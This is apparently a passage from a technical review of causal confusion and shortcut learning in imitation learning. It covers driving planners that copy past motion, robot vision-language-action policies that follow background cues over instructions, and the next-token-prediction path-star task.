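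The next step is to find the right mask, which cannot be done using held-out error. One version of the method draws a mask, runs the matching policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear regression that predicts reward from the mask, and uses it to draw more promising masks in later episodes. Finally, it keeps the features with positive weights.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two features, the pedestrian and the brake light. An episode earns a reward of 10 if the policy is shown only the pedestrian, 2 if it is shown both, and 0 otherwise. Showing the pedestrian raises the average reward from 0 to 6, while showing the light lowers it from 5 to 1. The regression gives the pedestrian a weight of 6 and the light a weight of −4, so the search keeps the pedestrian and hides the light.

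The other version uses an expert's answers to choose among masks. It runs policies with random masks to collect situations, and the expert says what to do in those where the policies disagree most. It then gives more weight to masks whose policies agree with the answers. Focusing on disagreements keeps the number of questions small, since most situations would not help distinguish the masks.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs found the correct features within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a form of the adversarial imitation described earlier, needed about 1,500 episodes to match this on Hopper. The Atari games have no list of features, so de Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The compression itself reduced the reward somewhat. The search recovered all of the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown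 and part of it in Enduro, compared with a network that used compressed screens without the digit. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games.

To check what the search had rejected, de Haan and colleagues set the rejected numbers in a compressed Pong screen to random values and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place, but the digit changed or became unreadable.

Thirty features allow about 1.07 billion masks, and fifty allow about 1.1 quadrillion. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, object that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features, so it requires too much computation for driving. The regression avoids part of this computation by estimating one weight per feature instead of testing every mask, but it must assume that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward.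 One network must still learn to act under any mask. When *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* compared methods on six simulated robots, this method could not run on two of them because their observations had too many dimensions.

The search also needs each feature to be either relevant or irrelevant, not a mix of both. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images also arrive with these features mixed, so the method depends on another network to separate them.

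### Cars that stop and do not restart

A planner can learn to repeat its past motion even if its input covers only the present moment. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained planners in the driving simulator CARLA to imitate a programmed expert with full knowledge of the simulated town. Their planner received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. It needs the current speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

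However, speed also predicts whether the expert will remain stopped. Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds. The rule "if the car is standing still, keep it still" is right in 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only when the light changes. A planner that learns this rule stops normally and then fails to start moving again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

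They trained planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Planners trained on more data failed this way more often, and the 10-hour planners produced most of the best overall results. Their explanation is that extra hours mostly add more examples of the most common situations, so the dataset grows faster in size than in variety.

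A more recent result complicates that explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on demonstrations from a script designed to move like a human operator. On one task, networks trained on 50,000 demonstrations performed slightly worse than networks trained on 10,000 from the same distribution. The same happened with networks four times as large. More data can therefore hurt performance even when its composition stays the same. Park and Levine did not measure inertia. Codevilla and colleagues may still be right about cars that fail to restart, but the overall decline in their planners' scores does not establish their explanation.

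To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's current speed from the image. This requires the image-processing layers to detect visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road or a traffic light, so the planner can base its decision on more than the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

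Fixing inertia can also make a planner less safe, because one that presses the throttle more readily will get stuck less but hit more cars. Codevilla and colleagues trained two planners on the same data with different random seeds. One collided more often, while the other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger. For this reason, Samsami and colleagues add the collision and timeout rates when they compare planners.

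Their own planner compresses an overhead view of the scene into 128 features and keeps only those whose past values improve a prediction of the car's future speed. This test is known as Granger causality, and only two features passed it. They report that in CARLA the planner had over 75% fewer inertia failures and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier planners. The test is easy to run because it needs only recorded data, but it identifies true causes only if the features include everything that influences the speed. That condition fails when a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver.

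### Position, speed and steering on nuPlan

The evidence from recorded human driving comes mainly from Cheng and colleagues. Their planner scored far better in the open-loop test, but far worse in closed loop, when it was given its past motion than when it wasn't. They also added the parts of the ego state (the car's own position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle) one at a time. All scores run from 0 to 100.

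| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| … and speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| … and acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| … and steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

Each planner given more inputs than position and heading matched the human driver more closely but drove worse than the planner given only those two. A planner can therefore still copy past motion when the past is hidden, because the present speed and steering angle result from what the driver has been doing. If the wheel is already turned, the driver is probably in the middle of a turn, and the planner can continue it without using the map.

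Cheng and colleagues support this reading with the left turn described earlier, in which a larger steering angle in the input sent the planned path off the road. That test is suggestive, but the angle of the wheels does affect where a car can go next. The altered angle may also never occur in that kind of scene, in which case the planner faced an unfamiliar combination of inputs. The test therefore shows that the planner is sensitive to the steering angle, but not how much of that sensitivity is a shortcut.

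Their remedy, the state dropout encoder, turns each quantity in the ego state into a separate vector and, during training, randomly discards the vectors for speed, acceleration and steering angle. It always keeps position and heading. A learned attention step weights the remaining vectors and combines them into one summary for the planner. In the final version, each of the three quantities that can be dropped is missing from three-quarters of the training examples, so the planner has to base its path on other information in the scene. It can still use all of the quantities when it drives.

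Dropout raised the closed-loop scores of the planner that receives the full ego state from 83.19 to 86.48 in replayed traffic and from 74.79 to 80.59 in reacting traffic, but lowered its open-loop score from 88.55 to 87.07. On scenarios chosen for their difficulty, the same two closed-loop scores rose from 67.57 to 72.68 and from 58.99 to 61.70. As the dropout rate increased from a quarter to three-quarters and reliance on the ego state fell, the score in replayed traffic rose from 81.70 to 86.48 and the open-loop score fell by about two points.

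Dropout's improvement over the planner that knows only its position and heading is much less certain. In ordinary scenarios, the improvement is about half a point in replayed traffic and one point in reacting traffic. In difficult scenarios with reacting traffic, the simpler planner is ahead, at 63.14. Cheng and colleagues report two scores for the full-state planner without dropout in the same reacting traffic, 77.52 and 74.79, so a difference of a point or two means little. Dropout's clear advantage is combining good driving with a much better open-loop score.

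Dropout was less successful when De Haan and colleagues tried it on their five tasks, training with random masks and then showing the policy every feature. It helped less than their search did on MountainCar and Hopper, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. A policy trained this way still receives the misleading feature and can follow it. Dropout weakens the policy's dependence on the feature without determining whether the feature is spurious. It is therefore better suited to speed and steering angle, which a planner should use for some parts of its decision, than to a digit that has no use.

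In the same nuPlan experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared nine planners, some learned, some rule-based and some a mixture of the two. The planners' open-loop scores had practically no relation to their closed-loop scores in replayed traffic (rank correlation of about −0.13). PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 46.32 in open loop and 90.05 in closed loop. PDM-Open, the learned component from the same developers, scored 84.14 in open loop and 52.80 in closed loop.

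Even an exact replay of the recorded human drive, which scored 100 in the open-loop test, scored only 75.86 when the other cars reacted, because the simulated cars did not behave as the real ones had.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite a related finding about planners that work directly from camera images. They report that *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that a simple network using the ego state could outscore the most advanced methods, which have intricate components. If so, an open-loop score can be very weak evidence of whether a planner has understood the images at all.

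### Erasing the previous action from the network

Masks and dropout act on the input, which makes them awkward to use when the network infers the previous action from several frames instead of receiving it as a separate input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes erasing information about the previous action from the network's internal activations instead.

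The paper tests for copying by measuring how well a policy's past actions predict its next one. It uses six simulated robots whose observations include joint positions but not speeds, so a single observation is incomplete. The experimenters trained imitators on pairs of consecutive observations, let them act, and then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the average squared prediction error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert.

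This evidence is indirect, because training an imitator to minimise squared error also smooths out the expert's irregularities, which makes its actions easier to predict. But the most predictable imitators tended to get the least reward relative to the expert, and some failures looked like copying. A simulated walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some imitators controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never moved from their resting position, like the cars that stay stopped at a green light.

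The proposed fix uses three networks. An encoder turns the observations into a summary e, a decoder chooses the action from e, and an adversary is trained to predict the previous action from e. Training rewards the encoder for making the adversary's predictions inaccurate.

In its simplest form this would remove too much. The previous action and the right next action are usually almost the same, so a summary that contains nothing about one contains little about the other. The experimenters therefore give the adversary the right next action as well. It then gains only from information about the previous action that the next action does not already provide, and the encoder has a reason to erase only that information. In symbols, the encoder maximises

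H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

the uncertainty that remains about the previous action after one knows both the summary and the next action. A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on more information than it needs.

The full method raised the reward on all six robots. The walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428, and Hopper's rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Hopper is also an unusually clear example of held-out error being a misleading measure of performance. With the adversary alone, the error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times that of the ordinary imitator, but the reward was more than twice as high.

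These experiments also show that removing past observations can make a planner worse. Ordinary imitators with two observations did better than those with one on five of the six robots, despite copying. On HalfCheetah, they scored 820 points with two observations and −38 with one. The earlier observation helped there because it revealed how fast the joints were moving. The paper reports no significant improvement from its method in experiments with images, so the method has not yet solved the problem for driving from cameras.

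### One past, several destinations

Most tests of copying use recorded drives, in which the future motion is consistent with the past, so a planner that extends its past motion will often end up in the right place. Zhou and colleagues break that link in a benchmark called Causality9k, which takes one second of recorded motion from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real drives, and assigns the car several different destinations. Because the history is the same for each destination, the planner cannot use it to work out which way to go.

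A search over the lanes generates the destinations from four manoeuvres: going straight, turning left, turning right and changing lane. Each lane change adds a penalty of 5 and each other manoeuvre a penalty of 1, and the search rejects routes whose penalties total more than 10. Each destination is as far from the start as the recorded one was. This turned 3,888 recorded scenarios into about 9,096.

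Zhou and colleagues tested MTR, a network that predicts six possible trajectories and had achieved top results in predicting recorded traffic. It came within two metres of the destination in 51.0% of runs in the original scenarios and 20.6% in Causality9k. They point out that this comparison is unfair because MTR is not given the destination, so they let the car follow whichever of the six trajectories ended closest to it, updating the choice at every step. The Causality9k figure then rose to 30.8%.

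That is still well below 51.0%, which suggests that the six predictions cluster around what usually follows a given second of driving. Copying may not fully explain the gap. Nobody drove the generated routes, and some may be harder than the recorded ones or barely possible from the car's starting speed.

Reinforcement learning is a natural remedy, because the reward depends on arriving safely and not on matching a recorded action. The planner also creates its own history while it learns, so repeating the last action no longer goes along with success. Zhou and colleagues trained a planner on MTR's internal features together with the car's location, speed and destination. They also trained one by reinforcement learning without MTR. These are the results on Causality9k, in per cent of runs:

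| Training | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Both | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

The combined planner arrived more often, but it crashed or left the road in 49.1% of runs, twice the rate of the imitator. Zhou and colleagues call the runs in the last column "stuck", but their definition includes cars that drove safely to the wrong place. Reinforcement learning mostly turned such runs into arrivals or accidents. With penalties for collisions and for leaving the road five times as large, cars left the road slightly less often but collided more often.

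One also cannot attribute the additional arrivals to less copying, because the combined planner receives the destination as an input, while the imitator uses it only to choose among finished trajectories. A planner trained purely by imitation but given the destination as an input would have made a better comparison.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Covariate shift is a simpler explanation for much of this evidence. It is a distribution shift in which a system meets different inputs, but the right action for each input stays the same. It causes the compounding errors described earlier, even without a spurious feature. Past motion can make these errors worse because a longer input can be unfamiliar in more ways. If covariate shift explains all of the evidence, developers should worry about which situations their data cover, not which features their planner uses.

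De Haan and colleagues regard causal confusion as one effect of distribution shift, because relying on a spurious feature does no harm until the correlation no longer holds. The disagreement is about whether identifying the feature adds anything.

One reason to doubt the causal account is that some remedies work without identifying any feature. DAgger lets the imitator act, asks the expert what to do in the situations that result, and adds the answers to the training data. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger eventually overcame the problem caused by adding the previous action to the imitator's input in their experiments, after hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action. However, the causal account predicts this too. When an imitator fails to brake and the expert answers "brake", the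 new example is one in which the previous action and the right action differ. Such examples both improve coverage and break the spurious correlation. The causal account adds the search for masks, which reached the same result with far fewer queries.

Better evidence comes from an attempt to improve coverage without new input from the expert. Cheng and colleagues moved the car slightly off its recorded position in the training data, adjusted its past motion to fit, and still trained the planner to produce the expert's path, which teaches it to recover from small errors. For the planner given only its position and heading, the closed-loop score rose from 71.86 to 85.99 when they also re-centred the map on the car's new position. A similar treatment did not help the planner given past motion, whose score went from 65.84 to 65.14. If that planner had only lacked recovery examples, it should have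 improved too. The adjusted history probably still predicted the expert's path, so the new examples did not discourage copying.

Without any of these changes to the training data, the planner with past motion trailed the simpler one by only six points. The 25-point gap in the earlier table is partly due to how much the simpler planner learned from the displaced examples. Covariate shift and copying both contribute to the gap.

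Park and Levine trained policies on a continuous stream of fresh demonstrations, so that no policy could fail by memorising a small dataset. Policies that saw the previous 24 states matched the demonstrations more closely than policies without history, but performed worse. Park and Levine mention copying and the larger input as possible reasons, without choosing between them. The experiment could not distinguish between them because every new demonstration came from the same script, so more data neither broke the correlation nor covered the imitator's mistakes.

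Another of their experiments, however, shows that success does not depend only on which situations the data covers. They gave policies the same information but changed the scale of some inputs, for instance by multiplying the position coordinates by 10 or by 0.1. The errors on the demonstrations were almost identical, but success rates differed widely. Since the data covered the same situations in every case, the difference must come from what the networks learned from it. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks favour features that are easy to extract, though the experiment did not involve the previous action.

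Neither account implies that a planner should ignore its past. The script in Park and Levine's experiments, like a person, commits to a path and follows it, so the right next movement depends partly on earlier decisions. Policies that chose each action from the current state alone almost always failed on two of the tasks. Policies that chose 25 actions at once and carried them all out did much better, as did a policy that at every step chose an action based on a state up to nine steps old. When Park and Levine made the script replan at every step, the advantage of committing to 25 actions shrank but did not disappear.

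An imitator can depend on the past too little as well as too much. A driver halfway past a cyclist should usually finish overtaking, but a planner with no record of the decision to overtake may waver between passing and falling back.

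## Robot policies that follow background cues instead of instructions

A camera image of a table with a cup and a sponge on it does not show which one the user wants, so a vision-language-action model controlling a robot arm has to get that from the written instruction. But if every demonstration of lifting the cup comes from one kitchen and every demonstration of lifting the sponge comes from another, the background also reveals the task, as the coloured walls did in the parcel-sorting example.

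Let T be the task, X the image, and H(T | X) the uncertainty about the task that remains given the image. The instruction can add at most H(T | X) to the policy's information about the right action. If two equally common tasks take place in the same kitchen, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the policy must use the instruction to do better than guessing. If each task has its own kitchen, the image identifies the task, and the network can fit the training data without learning to connect the instruction to the arm's movements.

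### Success without an instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction from three models that had learned the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, tasks sharing one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
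| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

The first two columns of scores are averages over four groups of tasks. The last column covers only the group where the scene stays the same and the instruction alone distinguishes the tasks. The models almost never succeed there, as one would expect if they infer the task from the scene in the other groups.

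*LangForce* (2026) describes a model that never received instructions, even in training. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a model that did receive them. So these tasks hardly require instructions, although the comparison does not show how much the model with instructions relied on them.

A more direct test is to keep a familiar scene but ask the robot to do something else that it could do there. When Fang and colleagues did this, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT were 0.4% and 78.6%. On one set of these tasks, removing the original target object raised the three models' average success rate from 20% to 40%. Some of that gain may come from a less cluttered table.

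They also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence while the robot acts. Their method computes one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without), with ω greater than 1.

The better of two versions raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of the original tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. It reduced completion of the original tasks more than it increased success on the requested ones. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in only 2.1% of trials. If a network has barely learned to use the instruction, the method has little useful difference to exaggerate.

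### How pooled datasets tie tasks to settings

The Open X-Embodiment dataset pools over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets. They converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers using pretrained vision networks, and measured a sub-dataset's diversity as

1 / average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²),

where a and b are the lists for two randomly chosen episodes and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Many near-identical pairs make the average large and the diversity small. The same calculation on pairs from different sub-datasets measures how far apart the sub-datasets are.

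Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than common web image datasets. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters, although most show similar indoor tabletops. Of their 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on this collection. The instruction was to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, but all three policies consistently picked up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

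Their theoretical argument considers two equally large sub-datasets. Let u be the task and v an irrelevant factor such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset u and v are independent, but the two sub-datasets have no tasks or viewpoints in common. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from, which is one bit of information about the task. Dividing this bit by the average of the entropies of u and v gives

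normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 bits and the result is one third. The viewpoint still reveals one bit, but there are now eight tasks, and the policy needs the instruction for the other two bits.

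Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit for overlapping sub-datasets, which falls to zero when both contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. The limit holds if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, but it is too optimistic in general because it counts a value as shared however rare it is. Suppose 99% of the episodes in one sub-dataset show task A and, independently, 99% use the left camera, while the other has the same proportions of task B and the right camera. Each sub-dataset contains both tasks and both cameras, so the formula gives a limit of zero, but the normalised mutual information between task and camera is about 0.86. Adding a few demonstrations in the other setting would therefore leave most of the correlation in place.

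Controlled experiments in LIBERO support the main argument. Xing and colleagues trained policies with one range of camera angles paired with one set of bowl positions and a second range paired with a second set, then tested them on the opposite pairings. When the ranges were wider or closer together, policies went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. They stopped following the camera angle before they learned to do the right task.

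More variety in the training data made the problem worse when that variety was correlated with the task. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, reduced the success rate of MiniVLA, a small model, to zero on the opposite pairings of task and viewpoint, because the ten viewpoints had split the data into ten isolated pieces.

In one experiment on a real robot arm, researchers fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed by one camera and another object filmed by a second camera, then swapped the cameras. Human judges scored each trial 1 if the robot attempted the task that went with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6, and the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, reduced the score to 0 and raised success to 75%,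 even though these demonstrations never showed the first two objects from the opposite cameras. They probably helped because each camera now went with two tasks, so the policy needed the instruction to tell them apart. Artificially generating each camera's view from the other's images also helped, with a score of 0.15 and 55% success.

Xing and colleagues draw three pieces of advice for collecting data:

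- Within each sub-dataset, vary both the relevant and the irrelevant factors, and vary them independently.
- Make the sub-datasets overlap in the factors that matter most, and keep the less important ones constant.
- If sub-datasets must differ, let them differ more in the tasks than in the surroundings.

The last point rests on an analysis of a linear model, in which a larger distance between two backgrounds makes the background easier for the network to use as a cue. The experiments do not show which irrelevant correlations the policies exploit in the full Open X-Embodiment data.

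### Crossing the task with the cue

The swapped cameras are an example of a crossed test, which Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define more generally. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. In training, task and cue share information:

I_train(T; Z) > 0.

The intended policy, π(A | U, T), depends on the instruction T, while a shortcut policy, π(A | U, Z), depends on the background cue Z instead. If training paired task 1 with cue 1 and task 2 with cue 2, the crossed test swaps the cues. Each instruction and each cue appeared in training, so an unfamiliar background cannot explain a failure.

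The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the cue's task. An episode cannot count as both a shortcut and a success, but it can be neither, for instance if the arm reaches for the right object and drops it. A policy can therefore have a shortcut rate of zero and still fail.

The remedy, task scrubbing, uses an adversary like the one that made imitators forget their previous action. Here the adversary is a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the network's image features. The loss is

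L = L_action + w L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. A gradient-reversal layer makes the image network increase L_task while the classifier reduces it. The features keep changing as a result, which makes the instruction a steadier guide to the task. The information does not disappear, since probes trained afterwards could still read the task from the image features.

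Gerigk and colleagues used two LIBERO tasks with widely separated camera angles and trained each model three times. These are the average percentages before and after scrubbing:

| Model | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Success, familiar pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

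For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of the three training runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. In a second simulator, where the background colour identified the task, scrubbing reduced π0.5's shortcut rate from 100% to 39%, but success on the familiar pairings also fell, from 97% to 57%.

Another test used a physical robot that placed a cup on the left or the right. The training data paired each side with a cup colour and included a blue towel in the background of one task. A variant of SmolVLA with an older vision-language network followed these cues in every crossed trial. After scrubbing, it succeeded in every crossed trial. Each condition had one trained policy.

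In the simulations, Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by its effect on the crossed test, which favours the method. They have no reliable way to choose w from familiar pairings alone, and developers who don't know the cue cannot run the crossed test. The method also needs task labels and was tested only with two tasks at a time.

A simpler approach, penalising attention to the image, raised the measured influence of language above 90% in every model, but the shortcut rate was still 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5. Greater attention to the instruction therefore does not guarantee that a policy will follow it.

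### Following the instruction to the wrong place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that a policy can respond to its instruction and still take a shortcut. They asked six models for a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location from the scene's original task. The three models of the π family used the instruction to select a memorised location, usually going to where the requested object had been in training even though it had moved.

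This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly carried out the scene's original task. The results may differ because many of their instructions named objects that were only in the background during training or were absent from it. The policy has no memorised location to match such an instruction, so the scene may determine what it does.

π0.5 could find the moved object in the image. When Zhang and colleagues moved a target, the network's attention for the object's name moved with it, but the arm usually returned to the old place. They traced this to two routes through the network. In one, the image-processing part reads the instruction and marks the named object, and the action-producing part then reads the image. In the other, the action-producing part reads the instruction directly.

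By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials. Standard tests would therefore not reveal the conflict between the two routes.

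Amplifying the instruction's whole effect, as Fang and colleagues did, therefore also amplifies the policy's tendency to move toward the old location. Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened the part of the effect that passes through the image and subtracted the direct part. On a benchmark with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

### Telling the robot what matters

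A person who demonstrates a task usually knows which objects matter and could tell the robot. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher sticks small printed markers on relevant objects and names others aloud during the demonstration. Software finds these objects in the images and blacks out everything else. The policy learns from the masked images, and part of its internal summary must also match the marker positions.

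When the robot later works alone, it has no markers or spoken hints. A second training stage therefore teaches another network to take the full image and produce the same summary that the first network produced from the masked image.

In a simulated task, the training demonstrations placed a red block on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the method almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. The method also did better than two alternatives in four real-world tasks with built-in coincidences, such as a yellow cup that always stood behind the button the robot had to press.

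Ten people then taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or about eleven without. Dai and colleagues trained policies on seven minutes of the pooled data from each condition. Policies trained with the hints succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary behavioural cloning. However, the cup always started in the same place, and ordinary cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% with the hints. Some of the gain may therefore come from more precise movement rather than less confusion about which objects matter.

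Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. Teachers may also forget a relevant object or name an irrelevant one. Masking leaves misleading features of the relevant object in place, so it would not remove a cue like the cup colour in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment.

### Mixing real and synthetic scenes

Tong and colleagues use a video generator to give recordings of real demonstrations a new background, texture or lighting while keeping the original outlines and movements, so the same action appears in many settings.

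Adding more of this material does not always help. They trained π0 to fold clothes using different mixtures and compared its predicted movements with recorded ones. Their robustness score is higher when errors fall in changed surroundings, and lower when errors rise in the original ones. It starts at 0 for real data alone:

| Synthetic episodes per real episode | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.37 |
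| 2 | 60.29 |
| 3 | 36.56 |
| 4 | 53.91 |
| 5 | 41.54 |

One method for choosing a mixture before training converts the mixture's images into features, finds the direction in which the features vary most, and divides the size of their average along that direction by the standard deviation. This method selected one synthetic episode per real one, which was close to the best mixture. But the measure is a rough guide, since its value was almost the same for five synthetic episodes as for none (0.1448 and 0.1423), although the robustness scores were 41.54 and 0.

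On a physical robot, π0's success at picking up a toy rose from 5% to 85% against a new background and from 40% to 70% in the original surroundings when synthetic scenes were added to its training data. For folding clothes, success rose from 10% to 85% against a new background and from 60% to 80% in the original surroundings. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Because the comparison policies learned from real data alone, these results support adding synthetic scenes but do not show how much the choice of mixture contributed. Tong and colleagues warn that errors in generated video can introduce new spurious correlations.

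### More data and larger models

Xing and colleagues observed shortcuts despite a million pooled episodes of training data, and a few demonstrations of a third object removed one of them. More data help if they make the task harder to predict from the surroundings, but adding further isolated collections can make the problem worse.

Larger models are not reliably better either. In Gerigk and colleagues' camera test, SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, which almost always did. Replacing its vision-language network with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of those tested, produced a policy that often took the shortcut. The models also differ in design and earlier training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

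Some evidence does favour broader training. In the test with coloured backgrounds, ordinary SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, compared with 100% for a version whose action-producing part had not been trained on earlier robot data. But π0 and π0.5 had also been trained on earlier robot data, and both had rates of 100% in the same test.

Zhang and colleagues found that π0 and π0.5 already differed before either model learned the LIBERO tasks. Both started from the same vision-language network, but after general robot training, only π0.5 could still locate a moved object by its name. The content of that training may therefore matter more than its quantity. Even so, π0.5 usually sent the arm to the object's old location in the test with moved objects.

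## Language models that find routes and choose tools by surface cues

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which trains a model to predict each token of a correct answer from the correct tokens before it. When the answer is a plan, every prediction after the first starts from a correct partial plan, so the model can learn to continue a plan without learning how to start one.

### The path-star task

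In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small route-finding problem to isolate this effect. The problem uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length leave a central start node and never meet again. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from start to goal.

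Suppose, as an invented example, that five arms leave node 7:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 55
- 7 → 31 → 8 → 90 → 22
- 7 → 64 → 19 → 2 → 47
- 7 → 5 → 76 → 33 → 81
- 7 → 28 → 50 → 11 → 69

If the goal is 47, the right answer is 7, 64, 19, 2, 47. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. The only edge to 47 comes from 2, the only edge to 2 comes from 19, and the only edge to 19 comes from 64, which is next to the start. But the model has to write 64 first, so it must finish this backward search internally before it writes any of the route. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that predicting this one token requires looking ahead along the whole arm.

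Teacher forcing splits the answer into four exercises:

| Nodes the model sees | Node to predict | Edges leaving the last node seen |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 5 |
| 7, 64 | 19 | 1 |
| 7, 64, 19 | 2 | 1 |
| 7, 64, 19, 2 | 47 | 1 |

In the last three exercises, the model can ignore the goal and just find the edge that starts at the previous node, then copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first exercise requires planning, and a model that guesses there is right 20% of the time. If it follows the rule in the other three, its average accuracy over the four exercises is 80%, but only 20% of its routes reach the goal.

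Following the edge from the last node is correct when the model is on the correct arm. In training, the correct answers ensure that the last node always lies on the way to the goal, just as the human driver kept the brake light informative. The rule depends on this correlation, which breaks when the model chooses the first node itself.

The cheat cannot predict the first node, so that node can still teach the model the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search is very hard to learn from this node alone. In the example, the search takes three look-ups. Suppose the model could perform any of ten operations at each look-up and only one was right. There would be 1,000 possible sequences. One wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so a sequence that is almost right does no better than one that is completely wrong. The model could learn the operations one at a time if training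 also rewarded it for finding 2 and 19 from the goal, but the cheat already predicts those nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan claim more generally, without formal proof, that under certain assumptions the learning time grows exponentially with the number of operations. They concede that the path-star task may violate these assumptions, because every look-up uses the same operation. A model biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

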